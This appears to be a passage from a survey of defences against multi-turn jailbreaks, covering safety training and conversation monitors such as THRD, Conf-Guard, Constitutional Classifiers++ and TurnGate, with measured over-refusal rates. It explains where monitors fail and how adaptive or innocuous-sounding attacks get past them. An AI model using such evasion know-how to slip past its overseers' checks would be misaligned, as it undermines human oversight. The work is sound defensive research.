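X-Boundary was about as safe as circuit breakers on this model and refused far fewer harmless prompts. But on the hardest of the four tests, its over-refusal rate rose from 13.7% to 28.7%. On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded slightly more often against X-Boundary than against circuit breakers, but its over-refusal rate was less than half as high.

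Here, circuit breakers trained on data that included harmful conversations reduced Crescendo's success rate from 34% to 10%, a much better result than the original version achieved in the Microsoft study in section four. The two studies used different goals and settings, but the contrast suggests that the earlier weakness came more from the training data than from the method.

Another group did not fully reproduce X-Boundary's advantage. When Ma and colleagues trained it on their own data, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 16.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.2% to 18.8% for Qwen3-8B. On XSB, a harder test of the same kind, over-refusal reached about 50% for both models. Their harmless conversations came from a general collection, so this version may have lacked the borderline examples that X-Boundary relies on.

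Ma and colleagues' own method has the same problem. Like TRACE, it trains the model to assess the user's intent and state a decision before replying. The simpler of its two rewards needs no judge, because the researchers already know whether each training conversation is an attack. The model earns 1 if its last decision is correct and it gives a reply, and 0 otherwise. Average safety over five sets of attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen, but over-refusal on XSB also rose, from 30.0% to 54.4% on Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% on Qwen. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but this seems an understatement when both models refuse more than half of XSB's harmless prompts.

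Adding more harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly in their experiments. The kind of harmless conversation may matter more. X-Boundary and TRACE both include harmless examples close to the harmful ones, and both did better on over-refusal in their developers' own tests. López-Ávila and colleagues also found less over-refusal on single requests when they added matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

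### Attacks left out of training

The main criticism of multi-turn training is that a model may learn to recognise particular attacks instead of harmful conversations in general. For example, training Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData, whose data came from ActorAttack, reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 79.0% to 21.4%. But X-Teaming, a different attack, reached 91.8% of its goals on the trained model, compared with 85.5% on the original.

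Other results are more encouraging. The following table gives success rates, in percent, for attacks that were absent from the training data of the defence tested.

| Defence | Attack left out of training | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | Crescendo | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| SafeMTData | X-Teaming | 85.5 | 91.8 |
| X-Boundary | Crescendo | 34.0 | 10.0 |
| X-Boundary | RedQueen | 25.0 | 1.0 |
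| He and colleagues | ActorAttack | 47.2 | 15.7 |
| He and colleagues | MUSE-A | 51.6 | 1.9 |
| TRACE | Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8 | 20.0 |
| TRACE | AMA | 48.3 | 19.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, judge-based reward | MultiBreak scripts | 40.2 | 0.8 |
| Ma and colleagues, judge-based reward | Human-written attacks (MHJ) | 62.0 | 28.9 |

Nearly all the defences also worked against attacks they had not been trained on, though often less well. TRACE cut successful attacks by about 84% for the five methods in its training data and by about 70% for the two others. In Miah and colleagues' tests, compared with ordinary Llama, the model trained on XGuard-Train did at least as well against the six attacks it had not trained on as against X-Teaming. This comparison is rough, because that model and ordinary Llama had also gone through different general training.

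The one clear failure in the table probably occurred because the attack was tuned to beat this defence. Rahman and colleagues chose X-Teaming's settings, such as the number of turns and plans, by testing them on a model trained on SafeMTData. None of the other defences in the table faced an attack tuned against them in this way. The attacks on TRACE did respond to the model's replies, but nobody had designed them to get around its assessments. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the list of cues could try to avoid them or manipulate the written assessment itself.

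Human-written attacks remain hard to stop even when they are not tuned to the new model. Ma and colleagues replayed the MHJ attacks from section three as fixed scripts, and between 25% and 42% still succeeded, depending on the model and the reward. The attacks were also partly familiar, since two of the five kinds of attack in the training data came from the study that produced MHJ.

Extra attempts also weaken the protection. Miah and colleagues tested TRACE on Llama with AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack that was not in the training data. The attack succeeded on 11.7% of the goals within three attempts and 38.3% within ten, still far below the original model's 67.5% and 90.8%.

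### What developers disclose

At least one large developer, OpenAI, now trains its models to use the whole conversation when judging a request. In May 2026, it reported that training ChatGPT to recognise harmful intent from context had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not give the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The work covered only these subjects, and OpenAI said it might later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

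OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes broader training against jailbreaks, using attacks generated by other models. OpenAI then tested Astra against attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI says these attackers are quite different from those used in training. Astra counts as safe on an attacker's goal only if it withstands every attempt. It did better than earlier models, which OpenAI considers promising evidence that the training generalises. The tests left out the finished product's additional safeguards, so they measure the model itself.

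OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the improvement extends to longer conversations and that Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests. If both results hold outside OpenAI's own tests, the trade-off in the small open models above is not inevitable. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although this figure isn't specific to conversations. The system card describes the training only briefly and doesn't specify whether OpenAI corrects only final replies or earlier ones too.

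Feng and colleagues' results in section three support the claim of progress, since Crescendo rarely succeeded against Astra. But the attacker they trained against Astra succeeded far more often. An attacker that has practised on the finished model is a harder test than OpenAI's held-out attackers, which were new to the model.

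## Monitors that score a conversation as a whole

A company that builds its product on another developer's model usually can't retrain that model, because it can't change the weights, but it can place a monitor between the user and the model. Many monitors judge one message or one reply at a time, so their developers need a way to combine those judgements into a verdict on the whole conversation.

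### Adding up scores for single messages

The method that needs the least computation scores each user message and combines the scores. Corll designed a monitor of this kind for proxies, which are programs that pass messages between an application and a model. The monitor searches for suspicious phrases because consulting another language model would add 100 to 500 milliseconds to every request. For example, a phrase meant to switch the model into an unrestricted mode scores 0.5, and a claim that an administrator has approved the request scores 0.3.

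An obvious way to combine the scores is a weighted average that gives later messages more weight. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If every message has the same score $s$, the weights cancel and the average is $s$, however long the conversation lasts. Forty messages that each score 0.5 still average 0.5, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 never fires. An average can't exceed the highest single score, so an attacker whose messages all stay below the threshold always gets past the monitor. The harmless opening of a gradual attack lowers the average further. In Corll's version the weights rise evenly from 1 to 2, so three messages that score zero followed by one that scores 0.9 average only 0.3.

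Corll's alternative, peak-plus-accumulation scoring, starts from the highest score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \min\bigl(1,\ s_{\max} + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(c-1) + b\bigr).$$

Here $m$ is the share of messages that contain a suspicious phrase, $c$ is the number of different kinds of phrase (at least one), and $b$ is a bonus for steadily rising scores or near-identical messages. A conversation of four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase now gets $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$, and the monitor blocks it. A conversation with one message that scores 0.3 and three harmless ones gets only 0.41.

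The formula removes the ceiling, but it measures the share of suspicious messages rather than their number, so forty matching messages score no higher than four. Taken literally, it would also give 0.95 to a conversation with a single message that scores 0.5.

In Corll's test, the monitor caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). The false positive rate is fairly convincing because nearly all the harmless conversations came from real users. The recall (the share of attacks caught) is less convincing because Corll assembled all but nine of the attacks from sentences that fit four of the monitor's own categories. The chart used for tuning also lists the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, so it's unclear how separate the two sets were.

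The monitor caught none of the attacks in two collections that use innocuous language, one of them in the style of Crescendo. If no message contains a suspicious phrase, every message scores zero, and no formula for combining the scores will help. Corll excluded these collections from the main results because a list of phrases can't track where a topic is heading. That limit is reasonable for such a simple tool, but it means the 90.8% doesn't measure how well the monitor detects gradual escalation.

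### Reading the conversation in two stages

To catch attacks written in innocuous language, a monitor has to process what the messages mean. The simplest design gives the whole conversation to a classifier, but the computation grows quickly with the conversation's length because a standard transformer compares every token with every other. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each needs about 37.7 million comparisons per layer.

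In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by first processing each message separately with a language model of 278 million parameters. The model converts each message into a summary of 768 numbers and keeps a similar list for every token. Processing 24 messages separately takes only about 1.6 million comparisons per layer.

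A smaller transformer then receives the summaries in order, with labels for each message's position and author. It compares the summaries, can also use individual tokens from any message, and estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. In the library example, each summary might look unremarkable, but the smaller transformer could detect that the questions move from detective novels in general to one book and then to one character.

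The researchers, at the security company Zscaler, tested their monitor on 14,038 conversations. The results, in percent, were:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Flagged conversations that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage transformer | 92.1 | 2.8 | 95.9 |
| Same first stage, summaries averaged | 75.6 | 4.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3 | 5.8 | 90.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1 | 4.3 | 91.7 |
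| Llama 3.3 70B, most recent four messages | 36.2 | 3.4 | 88.5 |

The second row is the most informative. Replacing the second stage with a plain average of the summaries lowered recall by 16.5 points and raised false positives. Averaging loses information about how messages relate to one another, even when the summaries capture the messages' meaning.

The comparison with Claude is less fair because the two-stage monitor had trained on 98,626 conversations, many from the same sources or of the same synthetic types as the test set. The researchers removed test conversations that shared an opening or an ending with the training data, but this can't remove similarities in style. The 92.1% is also an average over several kinds of attack, including coded text and a single harmful message inserted into a harmless conversation, so it isn't a detection rate for gradual escalation.

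When the monitor could not look back at individual tokens, it still caught 90.8% of attacks but flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations. The pattern of a conversation seems to reveal many attacks, but the monitor needs the actual words to clear honest users whose questions happen to escalate. The monitor also keeps only the 24 most recent messages, or twelve turns, so it can lose the start of a slow escalation.

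### False alarms when attacks are rare

The 95.9% in the table, known as precision, depends on how common attacks are. In this test, 5,856 of the 14,038 conversations (41.7%) were attacks. A popular chat product would normally see a far smaller share. If a share $p$ of conversations are attacks, and the monitor has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, its precision is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

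Applied to a million conversations, the monitor's reported rates give these results for different shares of attacks:

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7%, as in the test | about 384,000 | about 16,300 | 95.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,210 | about 27,700 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 921 | about 28,000 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | about 28,000 | 0.33% |

With one attack per 10,000 conversations, the monitor still catches 92% of attacks, but only about one alarm in 300 is real. The number of false alarms hardly changes as attacks become rarer, because almost all conversations are already harmless. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2.8% to about 0.009%.

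These figures assume that the 2.8% would hold in a real product. It might be lower there, because the test deliberately included harmless conversations that resemble attacks. It might also be much higher, as happened when Sheta and colleagues moved their gradient-based detector from artificial conversations to real ones.

### Warning the model instead of blocking the user

A false alarm does less harm if the monitor only warns the target model and doesn't block anything. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind, called STREAM. A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters checks the conversation for malicious intent. If it detects any, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the target model can then answer or refuse.

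The monitor was trained on 2,177 dialogues from known attacks. Human raters labelled each turn with a category and a severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning explaining each label, and the small model learned to produce similar reasoning and warnings. The raters knew the attacker's goal from the start, so they could recognise preparatory steps that look harmless. The monitor has to detect the same steps but isn't given the goal, so it could also flag honest users.

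The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with STREAM | o4-mini | o4-mini with STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 88 | 18 | 88 | 48 |
| ActorAttack | 62 | 14 | 66 | 30 |
| X-Teaming | 100 | 90 | 100 | 86 |
| Average | 83.3 | 40.7 | 84.7 | 58.0 |

STREAM worked well against Crescendo on GPT-4.1 but barely affected X-Teaming, perhaps because X-Teaming can revise its plan when one approach fails. The 51.2% reduction in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in GPT-4.1's average. The training clearly mattered, because the same small model without it reduced GPT-4.1's average only to 79.3%. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, did about as well, at 77.3%.

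The warnings also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU from 91.3% to 87.2%, although almost none of those questions should need a warning. Kuo and colleagues' other test of usefulness was school maths, so their results give little evidence of how the warnings affect harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

### Adding history to the latest message

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoid training altogether by prompting a language model for three judgements. (They are a different group from the Ma and colleagues of *ShallowDefend*.) The first rates the risk of the user's latest message, $R$, from 1 to 5. The others decide whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent and whether the target's last reply could help with later harm. THRD combines them as

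$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right)H,$$

where $H$ is zero if neither the history nor the last reply caused concern, and larger if one or both did. If the score has not fallen for three turns, THRD adds a further penalty. The target answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with extra caution up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

For illustration, suppose $H$ is 2. A message rated 3 would get a cautious answer by itself, but with this history it scores 4 and the target refuses. A message rated 1 rises to 3 and gets a cautious answer instead of a normal one. A message rated 5 stays at 5 because the factor in front of $H$ is then zero. The history adds the most to the score when the latest message looks harmless, which makes this scoring well suited to detecting gradual escalation.

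On Llama-3-8B, X-Teaming's success rate on the HarmBench goals fell from 86.7% to 1.6%, and on Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 100% to 4.0%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama and from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen. The researchers tried several versions of one prompt and reported the version that did best on this same test, so the true increase in over-refusal may be somewhat larger.

Once THRD refuses one message, it refuses every later message in the conversation. This rule lowers X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 5.2% to 1.6%, but it also means that a single false alarm locks an honest user out of the conversation. XSTest also can't measure this serious drawback, because it consists of single prompts. THRD adds about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card, mostly to analyse the conversation history.

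Ma and colleagues tested whether the order of the history mattered by shuffling it before the analysis. The success rate of Tempest, an attack that explores several branches of a conversation, rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They take this as confirmation that the monitor uses the order. It may, but the attack still almost always failed even with the history shuffled, so the content of the earlier turns seems to provide most of the protection.

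THRD's judgement of a reply affects only the next turn, so it can't hold back the reply itself. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the timing of a block in *One Turn Too Late* and developed a monitor called TurnGate.

### The neural barrier function

Engineers sometimes keep a robot safe by defining a set of safe states and blocking any action that would take the robot outside it. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat a conversation in the same way. (This Hu is not the Hu of the two-stage monitor.)

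Their monitor turns the user's message at turn $k$ into a list of numbers $u_k$ and updates a running state, $x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, which starts at zero. During training, a second network has to predict the target's reply from the state, so the state learns to track what the model is likely to write. A third network predicts how a judge would score that reply for harm from 1 to 5, where 5 counts as unsafe. The monitor blocks the message if

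$$P(5) - \max_{j \le 4} P(j) + \eta \ \ge\ 0,$$

where $P(j)$ is the predicted probability of score $j$, and $\eta$ is a safety margin. With no margin, the monitor blocks a message when an unsafe reply is at least as probable as the likeliest safe score. By these equations, the state depends only on the user's messages. The monitor therefore makes its decision without reading what the target actually wrote in earlier turns.

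The size of the margin makes a great difference. These are the results for GPT-4o, in percent:

| Setting | Crescendo, success rate | ActorAttack, success rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 56.5 | 60.0 | 87.0 |
| $\eta = 0$ | 48.5 | 21.0 | 85.1 |
| $\eta = 0.0001$ | 48.0 | 19.0 | 84.1 |
| $\eta = 0.001$ | 26.0 | 3.5 | 62.7 |

The researchers counted every blocked MMLU question as a wrong answer, so the strictest setting must have blocked about 28% of the questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly. They attribute this to the difference between MMLU's general-knowledge questions and the training data, which came from attack conversations. The monitor is useful against ActorAttack even without a margin, but against Crescendo it either helps little or blocks a large share of harmless exam questions.

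A margin of 0.001 can matter this much because the scores can be very close to zero. In one Crescendo conversation that the researchers show in full, the left side of the inequality, without the margin, was about −0.56 at the first turn, −0.001 at the third and 0.0002 at the sixth, when the monitor intervened.

Hu, Robey and Liu prove that a conversation stays safe if the monitor's condition holds for every message the user could plausibly send. Nobody can check every such message, so they assume that their collected attacks include the worst ones. The proof therefore does not guarantee safety against a new attack. Their monitor, a barrier function, also performed worse when another group tested it. In *TRACE*'s comparison, neither it nor a version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to conversations improved on STAIR's 31.4%.

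### What Conf-Guard guarantees

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a guarantee with a more realistic assumption. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting a threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Conf-Guard can be added to any monitor that gives a score at each turn, and it determines which score should end the conversation.

The developer collects $n$ attack conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each. Conf-Guard then picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of these attacks before the user saw that reply. With this threshold, Conf-Guard will stop the next attack in time with probability at least $\gamma$.

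With 99 collected attacks and $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, the threshold has to stop 95 of them. Suppose we add one new attack and rank all 100 from easiest to hardest to stop. If the new attack is equally likely to take any place, it has a 95% chance of being among the first 95, all of which the threshold stops. This holds even if the monitor's scores are poor.

The argument requires the new attack to be exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning that shuffling the conversations would not change the probabilities. The turns within a conversation can still depend on one another. The assumption holds, for example, if the collected and future attacks come from people drawn at random from the same pool. It fails if attackers invent a technique that the collection lacks or change their methods because of the monitor. When the researchers set the threshold using some attack strategies and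 tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either. A monitor with useless scores could satisfy it by stopping every conversation. With fewer than 19 collected attacks, a monitor must stop every conversation to satisfy a 95% guarantee, because $0.95(n+1)$ is larger than $n$, the number of attacks. The guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time, so an attacker who keeps trying may still get through.

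The researchers compared monitors at thresholds that stopped 5% of harmless conversations. The best version of Conf-Guard let through 3.4% to 12.5% of the automated attacks. It let through 19.8% of attacks with human-written messages, and 47.2% of them when the target model was instructed to comply readily.

The comparison also included the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, with and without the earlier turns. It did much worse with the history on all four sets of automated attacks, and on one set the share of attacks it missed rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. The history made little difference on the human-written attacks. Sheta and colleagues' detector also got worse with more history on one of their models. More context seems to help only if a monitor has learned to use it.

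Some monitors did well without seeing the conversation history. WildGuard, which read only the latest message and reply, missed 3.8% of the attacks in one of the automated sets. Conf-Guard ends the conversation at the first turn whose score crosses the threshold, rather than adding up suspicion over time. These results support Glukhov and colleagues' suggestion that output filters could stop many gradual attacks, at least when the harmful content appears in a single reply.

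### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's input and another that read the model's output on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get around the input classifier by scattering a request over a long text, and around the output classifier by having the model answer in coded terms. They replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, along with the conversation before it. In the library example, "It was the gardener" looks harmless on its own but not after a discussion of who benefits from the author's tricks.

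People trying to break the earlier system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, while those testing the exchange classifier found 2 in 226,000. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. All the tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the counts cover every kind of attack, so they don't measure how well the classifier handles gradual escalation.

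The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the earlier pair. The final system needs 3.5% as much as that pair because it works in two stages. A probe first checks all traffic by reading internal numbers that Claude already computes. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier that "screens both sides of a conversation" (Anthropic, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*).

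Earlier turns affect both stages, since Claude's internal activations at any point depend on all the text so far. This could also be a weakness, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a long, innocent history can make a harmful answer look benign to a probe. If that happened here, the conversation would never reach the stronger classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe differently, which may help. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange is also labeled "harmful". Ordinary training would teach the probe to give every such opening a moderately high score. Instead, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to the highest-scoring passages. The probe can then give an opening a low score and still flag the ending. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges by human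 attackers, the best probe used alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries, so it raised at most 500 false alarms per million queries. The Zscaler monitor would raise about 28,000 per million conversations, or 2.8%. A conversation can contain many queries, but even with ten in each, Anthropic's system would flag at most 0.5% of conversations. Its task is also easier, because most harmless conversations have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

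### Which monitors faced attackers who could adapt

A monitor that performs well on stored conversations may do worse once attackers can respond to it. The tests differed a great deal in this respect:

| Monitor | Source of the attacks | Could attackers respond to the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Peak plus accumulation | Conversations assembled from stored sentences | No |
| Two-stage transformer | Existing and synthetic conversations | No |
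| Conf-Guard | Conversations generated before it scored them | No |
| STREAM, THRD and the barrier function | Automated attacks on the protected model | Yes, to refusals and changed replies |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | People offered bounties for breaking it | Yes, that was the aim |

The automated attacks on STREAM, THRD and the barrier function could rephrase a message after a refusal, but they all predate these monitors, and nobody had tuned them to evade the monitors. Kuo and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the defence. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks optimised against THRD's prompts or scoring could weaken it, and Hu, Robey and Liu give a similar warning about the barrier function. Optimised attacks could have a large effect, judging by the attacker that Feng and colleagues trained against GPT-6 Astra.

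Anthropic's system faced the hardest test. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants in a similar programme had also failed to find such a method against an earlier two-stage version, but outside experts then found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. Determined experts may likewise be able to do more against the final system than these participants did.

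## When to stop a conversation, and what one conversation cannot show

A monitor can correctly recognise an attack but block it too early or too late. If it blocks the second message because the subject sounds sensitive, it also turns away honest users who ask the same thing. If it blocks the conversation one turn after the harmful answer, the user already has that answer. A detection rate for whole conversations may not reveal these timing errors, because both blocks may count as successful detections.

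Ma and colleagues defend THRD's reviewing replies only after delivery by arguing that a single partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation. That is reasonable for the early replies in an attack. But a successful attack eventually gets a reply that completes the violation, and reviewing that reply at the next turn is too late to withhold it.

### The harm-enabling turn

Shen and colleagues give a formal definition of the right moment to block. Let $g$ be a harmful goal, and let $x_t$ be everything a monitor could read at turn $t$, which includes the earlier turns, the user's latest message and the reply that the target model has written but not yet delivered. $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ is 1 if this text contains enough information for a capable person to achieve $g$, and 0 otherwise. The harm-enabling turn is then

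$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\},$$

or infinity if the conversation never gets that far.

In the library example, suppose several suspects remain after three turns about the author's tricks. At turn four, the user asks who benefits from one of the tricks, and the model drafts a reply that names the only character who does. Turn four is then the harm-enabling turn. If the model had drafted a vague reply instead, the harm-enabling turn would have come later or not at all. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish these two cases, so it has to block both or neither.

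This is the argument for checking a reply after the model has written it and before the user sees it. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor waiting for the reply must either delay the first word or let the user read an opening it can't take back.

### How TurnGate works

TurnGate is a monitor that makes this check. At each turn it reads $x_t$ and outputs "pass" or "block". After a "pass", the user receives the reply and the conversation continues, while after a "block", a refusal replaces the reply and the conversation ends. TurnGate's input does not include the goal $g$, so its decision is based on the conversation alone.

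To train it, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with the harm-enabling turn already marked. They built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset by giving an automated attacker harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. At each turn, the attacker tried several messages, continued from the most promising reply and went back to an earlier point after a refusal. A judge model checked after each reply whether the conversation contained enough to achieve the goal. The first "yes" marked the harm-enabling turn and ended that branch. A second model then checked that the conversation was sufficient at the marked turn, and Shen and colleagues verified that it had been insufficient one turn earlier.

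The same program produced the harmless half of the dataset, using innocent goals that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. There are 400 goals of each kind and 20 conversations per goal, which makes 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. All the conversations about one goal went into the same part of the data, so the final test used only new goals.

The harmful conversations stop at the harm-enabling turn, so a monitor in this test can block an attack early, on time or not at all, but never late. Shen and colleagues labeled the harmless conversations as having no harm-enabling turn because their goals are innocent, without checking whether the replies would also help someone with a worse goal.

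TurnGate starts from Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate the correct decision at each turn, then goes through reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Decision | Before the harm-enabling turn | At the harm-enabling turn | In a harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Penalty | Reward |
| Block | Penalty for blocking early | Reward | Penalty |

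Shen and colleagues chose between versions of the monitor using a score that gives partial credit for early blocks. A block at turn $\eta$, before the harm-enabling turn $t^*$, scores $\eta/t^*$. If the harm would have come at turn four, stopping the attack at turn two scores half as much as stopping it at turn four.

### Detection, timing and over-refusal

Shen and colleagues compared TurnGate with safety classifiers, general-purpose models that they prompted to act as monitors, and other versions of Qwen3-4B that they trained themselves. Some of the results, in percent, were:

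| Monitor | Harmless conversations stopped | Attacks stopped on time | Attacks stopped early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 17.4 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels for whole conversations | 39.1 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
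| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

Llama Guard 3 was almost useless against these attacks. The version of Qwen3-4B trained only to judge whether a whole conversation was harmful missed the fewest attacks, but it stopped most of them too early and also stopped 39.1% of the harmless conversations. The marked turns in the dataset clearly help a monitor avoid stopping conversations too early.

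TurnGate still stops only 41.4% of attacks at the right turn. Shen and colleagues credit the gain from reinforcement learning to more accurate decisions about the harm-enabling turn, but this explains only part of the gain. Misses fell by 20.2 percentage points, of which 7.1 became blocks at the right turn and 13.1 became early blocks. Stopping a real attacker early does no harm, but an honest user might have had the same conversation up to that point. In this test the extra early blocks seem to have affected honest users little, since the share of harmless conversations stopped rose only from 16.0% to 16.6%.

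That share, about one in six, would be intolerable in an ordinary chat product. It should be much lower on everyday traffic, because Shen and colleagues designed the harmless conversations to be difficult. One is a discussion of the sociology of drug trafficking in border regions. TurnGate let all three turns through, while three other monitors stopped the conversation at the first, second and third turns respectively. But even a small false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, as the previous section showed.

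It is less clear how much TurnGate gains from reading the replies. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it could read them, but its two versions also had different instructions. One was told to judge whether the latest exchange produced harmful content, and the other to judge where the user's messages were leading as a whole. All the trained versions of Qwen3-4B could read the replies, so there was no trained version without them for comparison. The argument for reading replies is convincing, but the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit.

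TurnGate's performance also depends partly on the subject it was trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version. Shen and colleagues call the drop moderate, although misses more than doubled in both cases. Oddly, when tested on their own subjects, the chemistry version stopped only 2.6% of harmless conversations and the cybersecurity version 7.1%, far fewer than the version trained on both.

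Shen and colleagues also let the attacker respond to TurnGate's blocks by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying another route. The attacker succeeded on 26% of the goals when allowed the fewest attempts and on nearly 68% when allowed five times as many. Against the strongest rival monitor, it succeeded on about 77% with the larger number of attempts. Blocking at the right moment therefore offers only limited protection against someone who can keep going back and trying again.

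### Training on the current turn alone

During reinforcement learning, TurnGate's decision at one turn is trained on the rewards from that turn and every later one. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues tested whether the later rewards are necessary. They trained the decision at turn $i$ on the sum

$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ and $T$ is the last turn. With $K = 0$ only the current turn's reward counts.

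At TurnGate's original blocking threshold, larger values of $K$ generally did better. But versions with different values of $K$ produced scores on different scales, so a fixed threshold favoured some of them. When Wei and colleagues chose the best threshold for each version on separate data, the difference almost disappeared. A combined score for timing and letting harmless conversations through was 0.661 with the current reward alone and 0.664 with all the remaining rewards. These two versions were also about equally good at ranking harm-enabling turns above other turns.

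Every version of the monitor read the whole conversation before each decision, and only the training signal changed, so the experiment doesn't show that a monitor can ignore the conversation's history. The reward for the current turn also depends on the history, since the same reply may complete a harmful task after one conversation but not after another. To test whether history is useful as input, researchers would have to hide the earlier turns from the monitor.

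The result may also depend on the training set-up. Wei and colleagues used recorded conversations, in which the monitor's decision to pass or block can't change what the user asks next, so later rewards probably carry little extra information. They could matter more if the monitor trained against a live attacker who changes tactics after each block.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose that everything in a harmful answer is already on the internet. The conversation still has a harm-enabling turn, but a block there prevents very little. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, propose a measure that takes this into account. For a set of harmful tasks $T$, they define misuse uplift as

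$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with a strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the weak model can do all the tasks, the strong model gives no uplift.

By this standard, many of the successes in earlier sections may matter less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% on HarmBench's tasks about chemistry, biology and cybercrime after a simple jailbreak. Tasks with real uplift were hard to find, and from 4,800 machine-written candidates, only 50 biology questions passed the filters for being harmful, answerable by strong models and too difficult for weak ones.

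If the definition counted only information that is hard to get elsewhere, a monitor would have to determine what is available elsewhere. A model may also provide real help by collecting scattered public facts, correcting the mistakes and putting everything in order, and this definition might not count that help.

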